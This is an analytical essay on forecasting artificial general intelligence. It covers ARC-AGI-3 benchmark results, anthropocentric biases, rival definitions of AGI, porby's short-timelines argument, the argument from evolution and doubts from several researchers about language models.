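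OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies another reason for the low scores. The testing software deleted a model's private reasoning after every move and also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

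OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, found a similar effect in September. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits the higher score to the "harness", the software around the model. This is only partly right, because GPT-5.6 Sol had scored no more than 38% with OpenAI's similar software. ARC Prize defends its standard software on the grounds that it treats every company's models alike and that a future AGI should be able to manage with only the notes it chooses to keep. The standard software is sensible for comparing models with each other, but the software that preserves reasoning seems fairer for comparing them with people, who can remember what they were thinking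 a move ago.

Anyone who took the early scores as a measure of the distance to AGI was proved wrong within months. ARC Prize itself had expected machines to keep needing more moves than people, but Astra needed fewer than the median person on 96% of levels.

The way ARC Prize chooses tasks also makes the distance look greater than it is. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its tasks are hard for AI and easy for people, and at least two untrained members of the public solved each task in the previous version. Such tasks are useful for finding what machines lack. But the tests leave out everything that is easy for machines and impossible for people, so a low score is weak evidence about a machine's overall abilities.

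### Right answers by a strange method

The other form of anthropocentric bias is "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a machine that does a task differently from people can't really do it. A small neural network trained by Neel Nanda and colleagues is a good test case. Its task was to add numbers on an imaginary clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 makes 37. They trained it on about 30% of the possible sums. At first it memorised those and failed on the rest. After much more training it got nearly all the sums right, including those it hadn't been trained on.

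The researchers then examined the network to find out how. It had learned to turn each number *a* into an angle *wa*, and to combine two angles with a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

It did this for several values of *w* and chose the answer that fitted them best. Children don't learn to add this way, but Millière and Rathkopf argue that this shouldn't matter, because competence depends on whether a method works in general. A network with a general method could be competent at addition, unlike one that had only memorised a table of sums.

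But it still matters how general the method is. This network has no way to add on a clock with 200 hours, which anyone who understood the idea could do. We can accept that the network can add, despite its strange method, and still not expect much else from it because its range is narrow.

### Human-like answers without the ability

Anthropomorphism is the opposite error, crediting a machine with human abilities because its answers look human. In January 2023, Christian Terwiesch, a professor at the Wharton business school, graded ChatGPT's answers to his final exam and gave it a B or B−. He gave top marks to its answer about finding the bottleneck in a production process. When another researcher then tested the same concept with a differently worded question, ChatGPT's answer was incoherent.

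A student who explains one answer well can almost certainly answer a related question, so examiners ask about a few topics and infer that the student knows the rest. This inference is much less safe for a language model, which may have learned from thousands of similar questions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the same point about IQ tests in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Language models can beat the average person on these tests, but the tests indicate wider abilities only in humans, if at all.

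ChatGPT has improved enormously since 2023, but fluent answers can still mislead. An AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco lost $62,000 in its first four months, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). It fell behind with the rent and approved leave indiscriminately. Someone who had only asked it for business advice might have expected it to do better. (Many shops run by people lose money too, so a fair test would need a comparison.)

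Interpreting an AI's test score as if a person had earned it makes forecasts too early. In 2023, GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam. A person with that score is nearly ready to practise law, so a forecaster who interpreted GPT-4's score the same way would have expected AI to replace junior lawyers very soon.

### Telling competence from imitation

One good way for forecasters to find out which error they are making is to change the surface details of a problem while keeping the ability it requires, and then remove any other difficulty the change has introduced. Suppose a model solves 90% of familiar problems and 40% of unfamiliar versions. The drop alone doesn't show whether the model lacks the ability. If the score returns to about 90% once the model has the same instructions as people, or a tool for some incidental part of the work, the model had the ability. If the score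 stays near 40%, the model was probably relying on familiarity.

When GPT-3 had trouble with scrambled-alphabet puzzles, the psychologists who had reported its earlier success argued that the puzzles require counting positions, which language models did badly. They found that a later model could solve them if it could write and run programs, which suggests that counting was a large part of the problem. People also have to keep track of positions, but Millière and Rathkopf note that this may not hold them back, especially if they can look at the alphabet again.

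Researchers can also look inside the network for the method it uses, as Nanda and his colleagues did. That gives stronger evidence than any score, but it is far harder with a large language model than with a small network that only adds.

### Do critics keep moving the goalposts?

Chess was once a standard test of machine intelligence, but it came to seem much less important after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who argues that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever a machine meets the old definition, so that humans stay special. The Turing test has also come to seem less important. In 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans, and the result got very little news coverage.

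The usual reply is that each success showed that the old test was poor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites François Chollet, who created the ARC tests. He argues that high scores measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data. A model can therefore score well without being able to reason about anything new.

This reply works for Deep Blue. People thought chess required general intelligence, but Deep Blue couldn't even play draughts, so they were wrong about chess. The reply is weaker for the language models of 2026, because models of the same kind prove theorems, write software and translate. They have much of the breadth that Deep Blue lacked, though they may be missing other things.

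The charge is most serious against a critic who accepts a test and then abandons it. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Gary Marcus of this. Marcus had helped write a definition of AGI, but when Jensen Huang announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, Marcus cited a different standard, ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. AGI Society explains that an AI has to complete at least eight of them. The bet dates from the end of 2024, before the definition, so Marcus didn't invent the tasks to exclude Astra. Forrester has a stronger case that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. One is to make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, which hardly any human has done.

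### How much should AGI resemble a person?

Definitions of AGI differ in how they use people as the measure. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that matches the range and level of a well-educated adult's cognitive abilities. The paper tests ten broad abilities, each worth a tenth of the total score. They come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of human test results. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%.

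Some of the tests, such as using a mouse to draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds, make sense mainly for people. The equal weights also limit how much any one strength can count. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher than GPT-5 in that subject.

Both models score zero for storing long-term memories. Developers work around this by giving a model a very long record to read, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". Dismissing this method only because people don't remember that way would be mechanistic chauvinism. But Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that it is costly and fails on work that needs weeks of accumulated context, a practical objection that developers could prove wrong. Huxiu describes a related weakness in Astra, which invents an efficient notation for a game but can't build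 on it in later tasks.

Economic definitions of AGI treat people as competitors. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, regardless of how they do it. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also considered using $100 billion in profit as the test, which involves no comparison with people. Hendrycks and colleagues object that products such as the iPhone earn billions without being intelligent. The definition had legal consequences because some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an expert panel would verify any claim that it had, but Huxiu reports that they have since replaced the AGI condition with a fixed term.

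Other definitions fall between these two. ARC Prize requires an AI to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Google DeepMind compares AI with people skilled at the task. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that DeepMind's "competent AGI" has to beat the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. That is a much higher bar than beating a randomly chosen adult, who would do badly at most professions.

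*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that AI is already AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. It checks the claim against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on human ability profiles or learning efficiency did not, and economic definitions needed evidence about jobs that nobody had supplied. One person did all the scoring, but the disagreement is clear from the definitions themselves.

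### The claim that AGI is already here

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current AI already has human-level intelligence. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had made a similar claim in 2023. Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can.

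They don't think any single test can settle the question, so they look for increasingly demanding evidence. Johnson, in an article for the University of California, describes their three tiers, from lowest to highest: ordinary conversation, expert work such as winning olympiad medals and solving PhD-level problems, and revolutionary discovery. In their view, the best models had reached the first two, and we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. They think many objections apply a stricter standard to machines than to people. For example, people also make things up, and Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent.

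Tim Maudlin, one of several philosophers who replied in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, argued that it isn't biased to ask how a system produces its answers. He used the old example of a giant look-up table, which could pass Turing's test without any intelligence. He wrote that you can recognise fruit at a glance in an ordinary grocery, but not if you know that people have been making convincing imitations. He is right that behaviour alone can't prove intelligence. But a model that solves problems nobody had solved before can't be looking up the answers, so his example describes the best current systems poorly.

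Daniel Story raised a different objection, that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do but call it anthropocentric to require motor control, even though people use it in some cognitive tasks. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Marcus and two colleagues also replied in *Nature*. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus says that people who claim AGI has arrived confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

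Story's objection matters most for forecasting. If general intelligence means doing well in many unrelated fields, Chen and colleagues are right and there is nothing left to forecast. But if AGI has to do *almost all* of people's cognitive tasks, excellent results in some fields can't make up for failures in others. For example, an office worker who was very good at mathematics but remembered nothing from one week to the next would soon lose her job.

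### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the assumption behind much of this debate, that all minds fit on one scale from less to more intelligent. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are countless goals and environments, and no principled way to decide how much each should count. For any formula that rated a system at 3.56, an equally plausible formula would give a very different number.

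Like LeCun, they regard human intelligence as specialised, since people can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. They call AI "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses combine in unfamiliar ways. It may surpass every expert on one problem and then make a mistake few people would make.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel illustrate this with image classifiers, which mislabel some pictures after changes too small for people to notice. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures in this way, gave them the wrong labels that the changes produced, and trained a new network on them. The labels looked like nonsense to people, but the new network labelled unaltered pictures far better than chance, so the invisible changes must have contained real information about the objects. This undercuts critics who took such mistakes as proof that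 the classifiers had learned nothing real about the objects. The mistakes can still do harm, but one bizarre mistake is weak evidence about everything else a system can do.

A single scale can still be useful for ranking AI models. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude Fable 5, released ten months later, scores about 162. This works reasonably well because developers build models in similar ways, so the models tend to improve at the same things. A person has a very different pattern of abilities, so no point on the index corresponds to "human-level".

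A forecast of "human-level AI" is incomplete until the forecaster specifies which tasks count, which people the AI has to match, and what tools and error rate the AI is allowed. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel question came close because it specified the tasks and the people.

### One profile, several dates

The profile that Hendrycks and colleagues published shows how much these choices matter. The last column extends each ability in a straight line from GPT-4 in March 2023 through GPT-5 in August 2025:

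| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Full marks at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% | 2028 |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% | reached |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% | reached |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 70% | 2026 |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% | 2032 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% | no progress |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 40% | 40% | no progress |
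| Vision | 0% | 40% | 2029 |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 60% | 2027 |
| Speed | 30% | 30% | no progress |
| Average | 27% | 57% | 2029 |

Two points are far too few for a serious forecast, and Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only these two models in August 2026. But the same profile gives several dates for AGI. Extending the average gives early 2029. Someone who thinks office work depends only on knowledge, literacy, mathematics and reasoning gets 2028. If notes and search tools can replace the two kinds of long-term memory, and speed doesn't matter, the date is 2032. If AGI needs full marks in everything, the trend gives no date.

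The 2029 date also contradicts the rest of the table. If three abilities stay where they are, the average can't rise above 77%, however good the other seven become.

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) criticises the ordinary average because it lets strength in one ability hide a complete lack of another. One alternative is the geometric mean, which for ten abilities is the tenth root of the scores multiplied together, so a single zero makes the result zero. Fourati reports 16% for GPT-5, but only after replacing its zero with a millionth. Replacing it with a thousandth would give about 31%. If a new model raised GPT-5's memory storage score from 0% to 30% and improved at nothing else, the ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, while the geometric mean would rise from 0% to 54%. Whether a forecaster saw a minor improvement or the removal of a major obstacle would depend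 on which mean they used.

By the time AI matches people in the last of the ten abilities, it will probably have far surpassed them in several others, as it arguably already has in mathematics. It could transform some professions years before it meets a definition of AGI that requires all ten.

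## If intelligence is computation, does it follow that AGI is near?

People who accept the deflationary view disagree by decades about when AGI will come. One of the most direct arguments for an early date is *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, a 2022 essay that the pseudonymous writer porby entered for an AI forecasting prize. Porby's median estimate was about 2030. Porby used "AGI" to mean an AI capable enough to threaten humanity's future if someone misused it or it had the wrong goals. That is a different milestone from doing nearly all cognitive tasks, though an AI that reached one would probably be close to the other.

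### Porby's argument

The essay is long and informal, but its main argument comes down to five steps:

1. Simple AI systems with severe built-in limits already do much of what people call intelligence.
2. The design of those systems isn't special, so progress could continue if that design reached a dead end.
3. The field is immature, and researchers still find big improvements easily.
4. Existing hardware is probably enough for AGI, given the right software.
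5. So researchers will probably find the right software by about 2030.

The first step relies on a limit of GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. For each token it produces, GPT-3 passes the text through 96 layers, however hard the question is. Long division takes more steps as the numbers get longer, so some numbers are too long for GPT-3 to divide in one pass. It also keeps nothing between passes except the text. Yet it could write stories and working code. Porby concluded that much of intelligence must be simpler than anyone had thought, perhaps simpler in some respects than long division.

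A commenter on *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* objected that people can't divide long numbers in one step either. That is a fair point, and it suggests letting the model write down its working to get around the limit. In 2022, Porby thought this might be the only breakthrough AGI still needed. Companies have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, and such models produced the mathematical results of 2026.

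Another reader compared the text on the internet to coal. People had built up a store of "fossilized" intelligence over centuries, and language models were burning through it. This is a stronger objection, because GPT-3's abilities might then be better evidence about its training text than about how simple intelligence is. The reader expected AI to run short of this text in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Reinforcement learning has weakened the objection, though mainly for work that a computer can check, because AI systems found proofs in 2026 that no text contained.

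The evidence for the second step was that a network of an older type could apparently match transformers of similar size. A commenter replied that if better designs were easy to find, companies would have found them already. Nearly all language models still use transformers, so the second step has had little testing at the largest scale. For the third step, porby noted that many advances began as hunches and that talented newcomers could make useful contributions within months. DeepMind found in 2022 that companies had been training models that were too big on too little text, which is also consistent with this step. Porby explained that few researchers had concentrated on using data better because they hadn't needed to.

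Porby was more than 90% confident of the fourth step. He also estimated that chips could still become far more efficient, but didn't think AGI would need that. Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who wrote *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, agrees about hardware, and in December 2025 he added an example from video games. Imitating a 1990 Super Nintendo perfectly required a PC with a 3-gigahertz processor, a thousand times as fast as the console's. But in the 1990s, imperfect imitations that still played the games ran on 25-megahertz PCs. Copying a machine exactly can therefore take about a hundred times more computing than doing its job, and the same may be true of brains.

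Only the fourth step relies directly on the deflationary view. If the brain did something other than computation, we couldn't use its FLOP/s to estimate how much hardware a machine needs. The first step relies on a milder assumption, that solving problems counts as intelligence whether or not the solver is conscious. The second and third steps are observations about research, and someone who rejected the deflationary view could accept both.

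The fifth step doesn't follow from the other four. They support the claim that better software would be enough, but not the claim that researchers will find it within eight years. *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025) records a sceptic's frustration with this sort of gap. The sceptic had often asked people who were confident that AGI was near to explain their reasoning, mostly without success. One of those confident people, the researcher Abram Demski, gave about a 50% chance of a rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029.

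Porby answered by proposing that people check their forecasts for consistency. Those who have been repeatedly surprised by AI progress should now expect AGI much earlier than they once did. In 2008 porby would have guessed 2080 or 2090, and moved to about 2050 after a program beat a champion at Go. Someone who says 2080 now, after the same surprises, should once have given a much later date, and few people did. The test helps expose dates that people chose because they sounded reasonable, but it doesn't apply to those who weren't surprised. One commenter had never been very surprised, because he thought AGI might need anywhere from zero to about 20 more breakthroughs.

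### How porby's predictions have done

It is too early to judge the 2030 date, but two of porby's shorter-term predictions are easier to check. One, which proved correct, was that if the field still saw a shortage of data as an obstacle by 2025, it would also see a promising way around it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training a model to reason on problems with checkable answers. A developer can have a model attempt 100,000 mathematics problems, keep the solutions that reach the right answer, and train the next model on them. Data remains a problem in fields where answers are harder to check.

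Porby's other prediction was that within five years, by autumn 2027, each of the biggest cloud companies would have 10,000 to 200,000 times the hardware needed to train GPT-3 in a month. Porby put that hardware at 1,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. By the chip speeds in the essay, an H100 is about 2.4 times as fast as an A100, so the range is roughly 4 million to 83 million H100s.

Google is already in the range. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that it holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total. Epoch AI also finds that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% at the end of 2025. The other four therefore averaged about 2.3 million each, a little over halfway to the bottom of the range, with almost two years to go. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI converts chips by their 8-bit speed, while porby used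 32-bit speeds.

The other four companies will probably get there. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Even if the total grows only 2.5-fold a year, it will be about five times as large by autumn 2027. If the companies keep their shares of the total, the other four will then average about 11.5 million H100s, or 28,000 of porby's units. At 3.3-fold a year, they will average about 45,000 units. The smallest of the four could still fall short, and no company is likely to get near 200,000.

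Companies may use only some of their chips to train AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Google divides its computing between its AI researchers, its other products and outside customers. According to Our World in Data, the largest training run with a published estimate is GPT-6 Astra's, at about 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That is about 3,000 times as much computation as GPT-3's training run used, or as much as 3,000 of porby's units would do in a month.

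Porby also supposed that Nvidia's production might grow fivefold in three years. Nvidia's quarterly data centre revenue rose from $3.8 billion in 2022 to $14.5 billion in 2023 and about $41 billion by mid-2025, nearly eleven times the 2022 figure. Revenue is an imperfect measure of production, as porby acknowledged, but the guess was clearly cautious.

Porby therefore understood the supply of computing and data well. These successes support the affordability claim much more than the 2030 date, which also depends on how good the software has to be.

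### The argument from evolution

A much older argument for expecting AGI is that evolution produced human intelligence without planning anything, so engineers, who can plan, should manage it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people achieved it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out the argument like this:

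1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. So human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce.
3. So human-level AI is not extremely hard for engineers to produce.
4. So engineers will probably produce it before long.

Inferring that engineers can build intelligence because evolution did requires a separate reason to think engineers are good at this kind of problem. One suggestion is that they could run evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals have about 10<sup>25</sup> neurons in total. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, so simulating them all in real time would take 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP/s. Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year would take 10<sup>37</sup> FLOP/s. All the AI chips in Epoch AI's estimate, running at their peak 8-bit speed, reach a total of about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s, which is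 250 trillion times too slow.

Engineers could skip much of this work, because a lot of evolution went into traits like resistance to parasites, and the process was never directed at intelligence in particular. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be a factor of 10<sup>5</sup>, 10<sup>10</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup>, so we can't determine from the calculation whether the approach is practical.

The argument that intelligence wasn't extremely hard to produce, since evolution produced it, has a less obvious flaw. Anyone who wonders about the odds must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, so they would see the same success whether it evolves on most planets that have life or on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup>. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

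How much this weakens the argument depends on how people should reason from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main theories with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group, such as everyone God created. If you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone in the heads case is in those rooms but only 1% of the people in the tails case are. In the case of evolution, if the group is all intelligent beings that evolved, every member sees that evolution succeeded, whatever the odds were, so our own existence is no evidence that it was easy.

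Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you should also favour possibilities in which more observers exist. Before you see your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Seeing the number then makes them equally likely. If intelligence is common, far more beings like us exist, so the assumption implies that we should be almost certain that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve. But it also implies that anyone who gives the slightest chance to there being infinitely many observers should be certain that there are. Many people find such conclusions too strong to draw from almost no evidence, and a forecast that relied on them would be fragile.

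Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, we need evidence that doesn't depend on our own existence. Octopuses, crows and elephants are all good at learning and using tools. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, so much of their intelligence evolved separately from ours, and our existence didn't require it to evolve. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes these animals as unbiased evidence. This is slightly too generous, because they inherited nervous systems from an ancestor they share with us, and evolving a nervous system may have taken extraordinary luck. The hard part of evolving human intelligence may also be getting from a crow's intelligence to a person's.

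Another clue is when humans appeared. If many people each have an hour to pick several locks by trial and error, most run out of time. The few who succeed spend about as long on a lock that takes ten hours on average as on one that takes a million years, because both have to open within the hour. The hard locks open at roughly random times during the hour.

The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson analyzed evolution in terms of "hard steps", developments so unlikely that each would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. Earth may have been habitable for about 4.4 billion years and has perhaps 1.1 billion left, so people appeared after 80% of the available time had passed. If there were *n* hard steps, the chance that all of them would happen that early, given that they all happened while Earth was habitable, is 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>.

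| Hard steps | Chance of finishing at least this early |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 1 in 5 billion |

There were probably only a handful of hard steps, and under the model it is very unlikely that more than one of them happened in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. This is moderately good news for AI developers. But the model limits only the number of hard steps, not how hard each one was, so the odds of a single step could still have been one in 10<sup>1000</sup>.

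Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution but doesn't refute it. That seems right, but even at full strength the argument wouldn't indicate when AGI will arrive. Birds had been flying for over 100 million years before the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, and they were no better evidence in 1900 than in 1500 that flight was possible. The difference by 1903 was that engineers had light engines and had tested wings in wind tunnels.

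### Learning something new

Several prominent doubters accept that a machine could match the brain but think language models lack something important. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defined intelligence in 2019 as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. A model that needs millions of examples of each skill is not very intelligent by this definition, even if it has many skills. He co-founded the company Ndea to build AI that uses neural networks to guide a search for short programs that explain a few examples.

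In August 2025 Chollet said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he had shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five, because models had begun to adapt to problems they hadn't seen before. A year later GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, as long as the software preserved its reasoning. This result answers much of his objection for short tasks, but it doesn't show that a model can learn a job over several months, as a new employee does.

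Byrnes has a similar doubt. He thinks people's main advantage over AI is the ability to figure out things they don't yet know how to do. In 2023 he was "quite confident" that building an AI as good at inventing new science as the mathematician John von Neumann would require important new ideas.

Byrnes points out that brains need far less computation to learn than language models do, relative to the computation they use to work. Raising a child to become a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky estimated the equivalent ratio for AI at several hundred million. Byrnes can't fully explain the gap, but it suggests that the brain learns much more efficiently. If researchers found out how, he thinks, they might be able to train an AGI on a gaming computer as well as run it on one.

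His view is therefore a poor reason to be sure that AGI is far away. It is hard to predict when new ideas will come, and the hardware is already available. In a 2025 essay, Byrnes argued that a brain-like approach could go from seeming irrelevant to surpassing people with very little further research. If he is right, forecasters who only extend the trends in language models would get no warning.

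The mathematical results of 2026 are direct evidence against the strongest form of this doubt. A model solved the invariant subspace problem, which nobody had known how to solve. But mathematics is only one part of what von Neumann did, and the models had been trained on nearly everything people had written about mathematics. A harder test would remove every mention of a concept, such as angular momentum, from a model's training text and then check whether the model could learn it from a few examples. This would be expensive because it would require training a large model specially for the test.

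### Learning from the physical world

Yann LeCun, who argued with Demis Hassabis about whether human intelligence is general, thinks language models learn from the wrong material. He often makes the point with a calculation. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second, the child has taken in

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10<sup>14</sup> bytes.

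That is about as much as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take one person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun left Meta to found a company that builds "world models", which learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next, including the results of their own actions. They are meant to predict the important features of a scene, such as where a ball will land, and ignore details such as the movement of every leaf.

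The calculation shows that vision supplies a great deal of data, but not that intelligence needs that data. People who are blind from birth reason as well as anyone else. Much of the visual data is also repetitive, though LeCun considers the repetition useful because it gives a learner patterns to find.

LeCun's predictions about language models have done badly. In 2022 he said that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. GPT-4 answered the question correctly about a year later. He also argued that small errors would accumulate until long answers became useless, but reasoning models often notice their mistakes and go back.

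His doubts about robots have fared better, but they matter mainly for forecasts that include physical work.

### Slow adoption

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a different reason to expect a long wait, one that doesn't depend on any limit to what computers can do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from adopting those products. They expect the largest economic effects to take decades because organisations and laws change slowly.

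Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of slow adoption is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned their buildings, put a small motor on each machine and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

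The evidence so far fits this view. AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected, while its effects on GDP and employment have stayed small. But their argument is mainly about what happens after a capability exists. An AI could do nearly all cognitive tasks in 2032 and still take until 2060 to transform the economy, so a forecaster could accept everything they say about adoption without changing the predicted date of AGI.

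Slow adoption could delay AGI itself if AI has to learn some work on the job. Nobody has written down everything a good hospital manager knows, and a hospital that won't let an AI manage anything won't produce the data to train an AI manager. The delay should be much shorter inside AI companies, which can adopt their own tools almost immediately. If AI research is enough to produce AGI, hospitals' caution won't delay it much.

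### Forecasting AGI without believing that machines think

People who reject the deflationary view can still expect AGI soon, just as people who accept it can expect a long wait. A forecaster might agree with John Searle that the man in the Chinese Room understands nothing, and think the same of every computer. She can still measure how long a task AI systems can complete, see that the length doubles every few months, and extend the trend, without assuming that the systems understand anything. If AGI means doing nearly all cognitive tasks, she should give the same date as someone who thinks machines understand everything they do, unless she expects the lack of understanding to make them fail.

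Porby's extreme example of ability without thought is an impossibly powerful computer that runs every program in turn, scores how well each one does some job, and keeps the best. It would find an excellent program for any job someone could score, including many that no person can do. Yet the search is only a loop that counts upwards and compares scores, and few people would say it thinks.

### How far the deflationary view should move a forecast

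Splitting the forecast into the three claims shows the effect. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a 90% chance that AGI is possible, a 95% chance that, if it is, companies can afford the computing by 2035, and a 40% chance that, if both are true, they find the algorithms by then. Multiplying these gives a 34% chance of AGI by 2035.

| Change | Chance of AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
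| Possibility rises to 100% | 38% |
| Affordability rises to 100% | 36% |
| Discoverability rises to 70% | 60% |
| Discoverability falls to 10% | 9% |

Becoming certain that AGI is possible adds only four percentage points to the forecast. The effect is larger for someone who started with serious doubts. If she had thought there was a 50% chance that AGI is possible, becoming certain would double her forecast from 19% to 38%, but it would also double her forecasts for every later year.

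The deflationary view may also raise the figure for discoverability a little, because if human intelligence has no uniquely human ingredient, training is less likely to get stuck for lack of one. But intelligence could be ordinary computation and still depend on thousands of separate tricks that take a century to find. Porby and Byrnes both think the core of intelligence is fairly simple, and this additional belief supports an early date far more than the deflationary view does.

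The view that intelligence is computation also matters less to forecasting as AI improves. In 1950 a forecaster needed a philosophical argument to believe that a machine could hold a conversation or prove a deep theorem. Machines now do both, so doubts about whether a machine could do something apply only to the tasks machines can't yet do.
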